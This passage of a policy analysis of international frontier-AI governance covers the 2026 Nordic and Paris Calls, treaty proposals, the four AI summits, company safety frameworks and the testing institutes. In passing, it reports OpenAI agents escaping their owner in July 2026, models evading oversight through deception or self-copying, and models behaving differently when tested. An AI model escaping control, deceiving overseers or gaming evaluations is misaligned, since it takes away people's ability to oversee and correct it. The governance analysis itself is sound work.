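Some features of AI make international agreement easier. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a frontier model might escape from its owner, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so governments with frontier developers have a direct interest in being cautious themselves. Heads of leading AI companies have publicly asked for international rules. Governments can also apply controls through the few firms that can make advanced chips, as they did through enrichment plants and reactors for nuclear weapons.

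### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland made the clearest attempt to begin with willing states by launching a joint appeal to other leaders. The full text is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026).

The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross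 certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suits the approach well, because the IAEA began work eleven years before the treaty that made its inspections important. An AI institution could likewise start with modest tasks and be ready if the United States and China ever agreed on limits.

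The Call has no legal force, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It asks companies for "mandatory" tests, which is odd because only a government can make a test compulsory, and the leaders did not promise to do so at home. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that they also did not openly ask for a slowdown.

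Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at launch. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21 a day later, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

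The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Three days later, ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported that France had still not signed, though another list published that day included it. ChannelNews suggested that some absent governments would rather launch their own text than sign someone else's. Britain's prime minister preferred to develop safety standards in the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

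No country with a leading frontier developer signed, so the signatories have no direct control over the models the Call concerns. They still have some influence, because the European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines is based in the Netherlands, and the Emirates host large data centres. The leaders did not say they would use this influence.

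The group seems to have formed largely through personal contacts. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, accepted Støre's invitation by text message within ten minutes. Carney had his own proposal for a "technology stability" body to help set norms. Personal contact is a quick way to gather governments that already agree, and it probably explains why the group's membership has so little to do with who builds the models.

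Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already had, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. His argument is strong for the EU's own rules, which the EU can enforce without anyone else's consent. But American prosecutors would have to bring most of the hacking cases, so his alternative depends on the US government, whose absence weakens the Call.

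In November the signatories' ideas reached some of the missing states. The declaration signed in Paris on 9 November lists the Call among the efforts that prepared the ground for it. Five of its nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had supported the Call from the start, while France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had not been among the launch signatories. The group was still growing when it published the text. An early Canadian list had only six governments, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The declaration remains open to others.

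The Paris text is more specific than the Call. Participants agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository. Developers also committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. On incidents, policy makers, researchers and developers committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements. But they set no deadline for a report and left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Fifteen of the Call's 20 original countries, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are missing from the list. The smaller group accepted somewhat more detailed promises, which fits the usual trade-off between size and detail, although Germany's commitments under the EU's AI Act go further than most of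 the Paris text.

Other follow-up has been looser. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their initiatives could strengthen wider cooperation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The wording suggests they meant the Call. At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. A year is very little time for a deep agreement,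 since the Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took nearly three years from the first American draft.

### Beginning with the two leaders or without them

Some researchers have written draft treaties that would start with the two countries missing from the Call. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025 by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

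Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the proposed limit. Members would track AI chips and keep them in facilities open to monitoring by inspectors. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The MIRI team acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and that better training methods could undermine the limits.

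In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens propose starting with a coalition of middle powers that would forbid superintelligence at home and put economic pressure on countries that continued to pursue it. The pressure would increase with each new member until even the United States and China found it better to join. Mint's column *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, published after the New Delhi summit, makes the political case for starting this way, arguing that the two leaders are unlikely to restrain themselves and that each can use the other's speed as an excuse.

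The proposals differ mainly over whether the leading states will act without pressure. MIRI's draft would cover the dangerous activity from its first day, but it cannot take effect until the United States and China agree. A middle-power coalition could begin immediately, but it would need to hurt the United States economically while its members rely on American technology and, in many cases, American troops. The research on trade penalties described earlier suggests that such a coalition benefits only when it already includes most of the world's economy. A middle-power core therefore looks like a poor way to force the leading states to accept a limit.

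Cooperation among middle powers looks useful as preparation for a treaty that includes the United States and China. Ireland, a small country without nuclear weapons, raised non-proliferation at the UN seven years before either superpower offered a draft, and the eight non-aligned states negotiating in Geneva helped get disarmament into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Middle powers today could develop inspection methods, train evaluators, and agree among themselves on what counts as a serious incident. This work would be useful even if the United States and China never signed anything, whereas a treaty meant only to restrain them would not.

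### When latecomers reject the founders' rules

Any plan to start with a few states has to allow for the possibility that states invited later will refuse rules they did not write. On the day in June 1970 that Norway, Britain, Ireland and Denmark opened talks on joining the European Community, its six members agreed to give all members equal access to one another's fishing waters. Norway had some of the richest fishing grounds in Europe, and its voters rejected membership in 1972, partly because of this rule.

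The rules on cybercrime led to a more serious split. Council of Europe members wrote a convention with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in 2001. Dozens of other countries joined, but Russia refused, and India hesitated partly because it had not helped draft the convention. In 2019 Russia persuaded the General Assembly, by 79 votes to 60, to begin work on a separate UN treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. Critics say the UN treaty gives authoritarian governments too much help in pursuing dissidents. The 2001 convention survived, but the countries that wrote it lost control of the wider process.

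States that join a group late sometimes accept rules they did not write. Ten countries entered the European Union in 2004 after adopting tens of thousands of pages of its law, because membership was worth it to them. India and China, however, joined the Montreal Protocol after its founding members changed its terms. States seem to accept existing rules when they badly want what the group offers, and to demand changes when the group needs them more than they need it.

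By that test, the objection is weak for most countries. Kenya or Kazakhstan could gain testing expertise and perhaps computing power from an AI agreement, and both have already signed the Call. The participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which could help persuade countries to join, as the ozone fund did in 1990. The objection is strong for the United States and China, which need little from such a group but are essential to an agreement on frontier models.

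China already sees proposals for a slowdown as rules written to benefit others. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while the United States still leads, just as cheaper electricity and better models are improving China's position. On this reading, a limit set in 2027 would look to Beijing much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off looked to Delhi. China would find a fixed ceiling that it could also reach easier to accept than a freeze at each country's present level, but American negotiators would like that ceiling less because it would allow China to catch up.

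Founders can make their rules easier for later members to accept. The Montreal Protocol's members let a vote change its numerical limits and gave developing countries half the seats on the committee that ran its fund. An AI agreement could keep its thresholds in an annex with a fixed review date, which it would need anyway because training keeps getting cheaper. It could also promise to renegotiate the whole annex when a state with a frontier developer joins. These measures would make the founders' own rules less secure. In the example of the five states, the higher level lasted only because latecomers could not vote it down.

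China has also become a founder of an international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it promoted as an open alternative to American groupings. The Brussels Times reports that the organization came into being on 29 July 2026. If one group writes its rules without China and the other without the United States, each will be asking the other's leading member to accept a finished text, as is now the case with the two cybercrime treaties.

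## What the AI summits have produced

The United States and China both signed the declarations at two of the four AI summits, the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and the latest in New Delhi in February 2026. China did not sign the texts from Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the statement from Paris in February 2025. None of these texts is legally binding. Most of the verifiable results came from companies and officials who kept working between the meetings.

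### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened the first summit devoted mainly to frontier AI. Two months beforehand, his government published five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, international cooperation, safety measures for companies, joint research, and examples of beneficial uses of AI. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

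Sunak's most disputed decision was to invite China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation, but he did not, and a Chinese vice-minister attended. Officials settled the declaration's wording in advance, and Britain published it on the opening day with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined almost a year later.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they acknowledged the problem of keeping models in line with human intentions. However, they promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop domestic policies that might differ between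 countries, and meet again in 2024. Only the promise to meet again was specific enough to tell whether governments had kept it. The declaration is mainly valuable as a record that the American and Chinese governments both accepted that such dangers exist.

A smaller group went further on the second day, when ten countries and the European Union met nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to discuss government testing of new models. China did not take part. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to invest in testing, depending on their circumstances, and to share results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. The companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests.

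In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to early access had not yet given it to the British institute, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access later improved, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that they had examined before release.

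Participants at Bletchley Park also raised several stronger ideas, including turning voluntary commitments into law, presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and letting governments test models during training. They agreed to return to these at the next two summits. The Seoul summit took up part of this agenda, and the Paris summit almost none of it.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. The Seoul Declaration came from the leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union that had joined the testing session at Bletchley Park, so China was again outside this inner group.

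Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed the Bletchley Declaration but not this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The ministers described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had. Their examples were a model that meaningfully helps someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. All the government texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

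The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This was a weak commitment, but it had a deadline. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and governments have not agreed on common ones since.

### Paris and New Delhi

France wanted a broader summit, with five workstreams on AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance. Safety was only one part of the trust workstream. Shortly before the summit, Velasco warned in *The AI Summit Series* that this breadth would make the series harder to tell apart from other forums and leave ministers little time for any single subject. France also used the summit to attract investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according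 to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU governments had voted to endorse the summit statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the opening. The final version (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Its signatories praised the first two summits' work on safety, "note[d]" the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. It does not mention frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control.

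That list has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64, possibly because some joined late. China, France and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported that the vice president told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not cover national security enough. It denied following Washington and signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability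 and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to identify anything in the statement that the government disagreed with.

India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the next one a year later. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, described three goals in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026): to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, to present India as a supplier of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for poorer countries. Seven working groups covered nearly every subject connected with AI. Singh said that the safety of frontier models was still up for discussion, but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park".

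About 118 countries took part in India's summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, and India also let in the general public. Civil society groups held sessions in the main programme, but *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers shut them out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives.

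The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that went to EU governments on 10 February, about a week before the summit. India published the final text late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Counts of the countries and international organisations that endorsed it differ, with 88 in Fortune's article, 89 in DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) and 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

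Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. DGA Group noted that few Chinese delegates attended and that the Americans were more visible. Lunar New Year fell in the same week, which may partly explain the low Chinese attendance. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it commits governments to so little. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) begins from the principle that humanity should share the benefits of AI. It supports wider access to the technology through voluntary initiatives, with respect for national sovereignty. Hickok and colleagues pointed out that the declaration has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone keeps these promises.

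The companies' promises in New Delhi were more specific. Singh had hoped that frontier developers would share data with governments on how people use their models. The companies agreed only to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on usage by the next summit and to improve tests in different languages and cultures, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The Asia Group expected them to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima Process. Anyone will be able to check in June 2027 whether the findings have appeared. The promise to publish required little of Anthropic, which was already publishing such data.

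| Summit | Who signed the main government texts | United States | China | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Nine companies would support independent testing of their next models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Signed both | Signed neither | Sixteen companies would publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit |
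| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed | Nothing new on safety in the statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 to 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Frontier developers would publish findings on AI use and improve tests in more languages |

The number of signatories grew as frontier safety took up less of the summit texts. Downs and colleagues would expect participation to rise as texts become less demanding, although none of the four government texts was very demanding. A simpler explanation is that each host invited more countries than the last and chose subjects that mattered to them.

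### What companies did after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most precise promises any of the summits has produced. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Zhipu from China, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more, including Nvidia and two Chinese developers, joined before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20.

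Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. The full text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires a company to:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and check how close its models are to them;
- explain how it will keep the risks below those thresholds;
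- set out what it will do if a model reaches them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all;
- explain publicly how it is carrying all this out, except where the explanation would increase risk or reveal very sensitive commercial information.

This is a working commitment in the sense used earlier, because it has a deadline, a named set of companies and a required document whose existence can be checked. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company must also explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, "if at all", so it could comply by saying that they don't. Neither Britain nor South Korea appointed anyone to check compliance.

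Most of the larger developers met the deadline. In late 2025 METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, joined later. The six original signatories not on METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The number may have grown since, because European rules now require developers of the most powerful models on the EU market to write similar frameworks.

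The effect of this promise is unusually easy to estimate. It required little new from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had frameworks. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Emirati company G42 and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. They are unlikely to have all finished in the same fortnight without the promise. xAI published only a draft, and it missed its own deadline for the final version, which came out in August.

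The quality of the frameworks is much more doubtful. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published an assessment of all twelve against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would still have scored only 52 percent. Almost none had quantified the risk it would accept or defined the capabilities that would make it pause development. The criteria are demanding, and SaferAI campaigns for stricter standards, so the low scores probably reflect the gap between AI and industries such as aviation or nuclear power more than bad faith. The missing pause conditions are harder to excuse, because the companies had promised in Seoul to set out what they would do when a model crossed a threshold.

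The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but did not say when, which has left room for disputes over compliance. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and both sides could defend their reading.

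OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This weakens the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high, since the threshold could now depend on what competitors release. The change did not clearly breach the text of that promise, because OpenAI announced it and gave its reasons.

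The commitments also made it easier for governments to write similar requirements into law, because most of the affected companies had already written a safety framework. California passed an act in September 2025 that obliges large frontier developers to publish and follow one, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for one too. Lawmakers might have done this without the Seoul summit, as the first company frameworks were older than the commitments. These rules do not cover Zhipu's work in China.

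### The scientific report

Governments at Bletchley Park asked for a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Ninety-six experts contributed, and the UN, the EU, the OECD and 30 countries, including China, nominated members of the panel that advised them. Two shorter updates came out in autumn 2025, and a second edition in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

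The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies. Its first edition described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which risk wasting effort if they act early on weak evidence and acting too late if they wait for stronger evidence. The second reported that some models now behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which makes pre-release tests less reliable.

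The report is a best-effort good, as discussed earlier. Britain paid for most of the work, every country can read the result, and none had to give anything up. Continuing the report has been harder than starting it. According to Time magazine, the United States declined to back the second edition after supporting the first. The UN panel that Bengio now co-chairs does much the same job for a wider membership, so governments may eventually ask why they need both.

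### The network of institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit. In Seoul, the leaders of the ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network", in which institutes would exchange tests, data and information about models and monitor safety incidents. Officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text but did not join in their own right, and China was not a founding member. Kenya joined although it had not been in the Seoul leaders' group.

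The members have run joint tests. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 the network tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A third exercise, published that July, examined fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

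These exercises have helped develop shared testing methods, the least contentious of the safety tasks. They also addressed the risk that rich countries' institutes would test only in their own languages. But the network as a whole worked on models that were already public. Tests of unreleased models have depended on agreements between individual companies and governments, mainly the British and the American.

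The British and American institutes and their international network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name suited the American government, which dislikes the language of AI safety but still wants reliable tests, and the United States remained a member. The network may have lost some of its purpose, since its first members had also talked of monitoring incidents, but its published work has been almost entirely about evaluation.

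### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting on AI at the Élysée Palace, with about 50 people joining by video. The meeting was not part of the summit series, and its text is separate from the statement of the 2025 Paris summit. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is about the risks of frontier models, whereas the 2025 statement was about access, jobs and sustainability. The Élysée published the text under that title, and the Dutch government published the same text as a "declaration".

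The two texts also have different supporters. Britain refused the 2025 statement but signed the Call, while China signed the statement but not the Call. The United States signed neither, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November meeting. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone.

Early lists of the Paris Call's signatories differed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also listed nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have now signed both the Call and the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu did not sign the Call, so it covers fewer of the leading developers than the Seoul commitments did.

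The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. This promise includes the shared public repository of findings mentioned earlier. Developers also promised to support independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could claim to comply without changing what it does.

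The developers' promise of shutdown mechanisms goes further than most earlier promises, which mainly concerned models on release, because it also covers training and internal use. But the signatories did not say what should trigger a shutdown or who could order one. The promise applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it does not cover copies that others have downloaded, and several signatories publish their models' weights.

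The signatories want a common way to classify incidents and timely sharing of information about serious cyber and AI control failures among companies, among governments and between the two, but they set no deadline for reports. Governments made one firmer promise, to offer confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, rightly complained that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc rightly noted that it contains no shared risk limits. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to set its own limit and to stop if it could not stay below it, but the Call has no equivalent. Its signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. That is a substantial commitment in the European Union but a very weak one where a government has set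 no standards. The signatories also named no one to check compliance and set no deadline for the repository or the evaluation framework.

The Call covers two subjects that the summits had hardly touched, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It is only a month old, so it is too early to say what its signatories will do. A good early test will be whether the repository contains comparable results from several companies by the middle of 2027.

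### Geneva and the Emirates

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced this at the New Delhi summit, after his government had arranged the financing, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre, back to back with AI for Good, an annual event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, and a month after the second UN Global Dialogue in New York.

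The Swiss have chosen two priorities for the Geneva summit: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, also wants to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue" (NDTV, 2026). That would address a weakness, as no summit so far has begun by reviewing what governments and companies promised at the previous one. Delegates in Geneva could review the New Delhi pledge on usage data, which falls due then, and the Paris Call, which will be seven months old.

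Safety is again one of the headline themes for the Geneva summit, but the Swiss wording refers to the safe use of AI, which could exclude what happens inside laboratories before release. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer researchers and campaigners from poorer countries will be able to come to Geneva than came to New Delhi, and that the priorities India promoted will fade.

The United Arab Emirates expects to host in 2028. Parmelin named it as the next host in his own announcement, and the Emirates said it would also co-host the Geneva meeting. In April 2026, Hickok and colleagues still regarded both roles as unconfirmed.

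## Which format the AI summits resemble

No charter or treaty set up the AI summits, so their format depends on how each host runs them. The hosts have borrowed from several formats without fully adopting any.

At the AI summits, as at a treaty conference, officials from many governments negotiate a text, mostly before the meeting opens. But the text is not a treaty, governments do not agree on a mandate or rules of procedure beforehand, and a state that dislikes the result can decline to sign. A host that badly wants one state's signature may still bargain as if the summit required consensus. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the 2025 statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The published statement left out existential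 risk but discussed energy use, and the United States refused to sign it.

The summits are not parliamentary diplomacy either, because nobody votes and a host can publish its text without a minimum number of signatures. The New Delhi summit came closest in tone to the UN General Assembly. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes the declaration as largely aspirational, with language drawn from past UN resolutions.

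The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits were broad meetings that contained a minilateral group. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to the 2023 summit. The list included the United States and China but also Rwanda, Chile and the Philippines, so Britain was not choosing only the states that mattered most to frontier AI. Ten countries and the EU formed the smaller group, which met separately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes these as twin tracks, a large one with China and a small one for American allies. Members of the small group mostly agreed with each other already, and it left out China, one of the two countries that would have to consent to a limit on frontier AI.

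The summits are not a club either. Any government can read the texts, use the scientific report and sign late, as New Zealand did. The closest thing to a members' benefit was the small group's plan to share test results, but the group intended to share them with any country where a model would be used. The material rewards go mostly to the host. India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges around its summit, according to IAPS. Such rewards give governments a good reason to host a summit but not to keep the promises made there.

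The AI summit series is best described as a host-led forum with texts that participants can choose to endorse. It started with a minilateral group inside a wider meeting. By the New Delhi summit, the wider meeting was nearly as large as a plenary body, though without the rules of one, and the minilateral group had stopped issuing its own texts.

| Summit | Countries taking part | Nearest format | What set it apart |
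|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Minilateral group inside a wider meeting | China joined the wider meeting |
| Seoul, 2024 | Nearly the same | Minilateral group inside a wider meeting | Two hosts, and companies made the main promises |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 90 expected | Open forum | Two members of the smaller group refused to sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 118 | Open forum, close to plenary | The public could attend, and both leading powers signed |
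| Geneva, 2027 | Not yet known | Open forum | Mainly for ministers, with no leaders' meeting |

Switzerland dropped the leaders' meeting to limit costs, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*.

### Why the later summits said less about safety

A longer guest list could weaken a text because the wording has to suit more governments. Alternatively, the hosts after Bletchley Park may have cared about other subjects. The timing favours the second explanation. The Seoul organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda while inviting almost the same countries as Britain had. Anne Bouverot, who ran the Paris summit for President Macron, had co-chaired a French commission that called for a €500 million fund for public interest AI, help with computing costs for developing countries, and a World AI Organization. The commission had made these proposals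 by March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit and well before France sent out its invitations.

The companies' promises do not need the approval of 118 governments, so they help test whether the number of states was the main problem. If it were, the companies could have promised as much in New Delhi as in Seoul, but IAPS found that their New Delhi promises were much less concerned with severe risks.

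Governments of countries without a major AI industry do not generally refuse to discuss frontier risks. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, for example, all signed the Norwegian and Finnish call of September 2026.

American policy also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. The conditions the United States reportedly set would have been as hard to meet in a group of ten as in a group of sixty, so they are not really evidence about the effect of group size.

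France provides the best evidence that a summit's size shapes what it covers. In 2025 it got 58 countries to sign a statement with almost nothing on frontier safety, and in 2026 it got nine governments to sign a detailed text about it. But the Hugging Face attack came in between, and France chose safety as the subject in 2026. Size and agenda are also hard to separate, since a host that wants to talk about development will invite more developing countries. With four summits to go on, the hosts' choices look like the better explanation, and wider attendance probably reinforced them.

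Geneva will be a further test, because Swiss politicians are still arguing over its agenda. In October, members of every group in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, asked the government to focus the summit on extreme risks and aim for verifiable results, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Their motions would instruct the government to work for internationally agreed minimum standards for the most capable models. Cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that the government is ready to accept the motions but gave no reasons. The National Council decides next. The government opposed another motion, for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the aim (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026)). The minister in charge, Albert Rösti,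 had said earlier that Switzerland would argue for minimal international regulation. If Geneva attracts as many countries as New Delhi and still produces a text on frontier risks, the size of the meeting will look even less important.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

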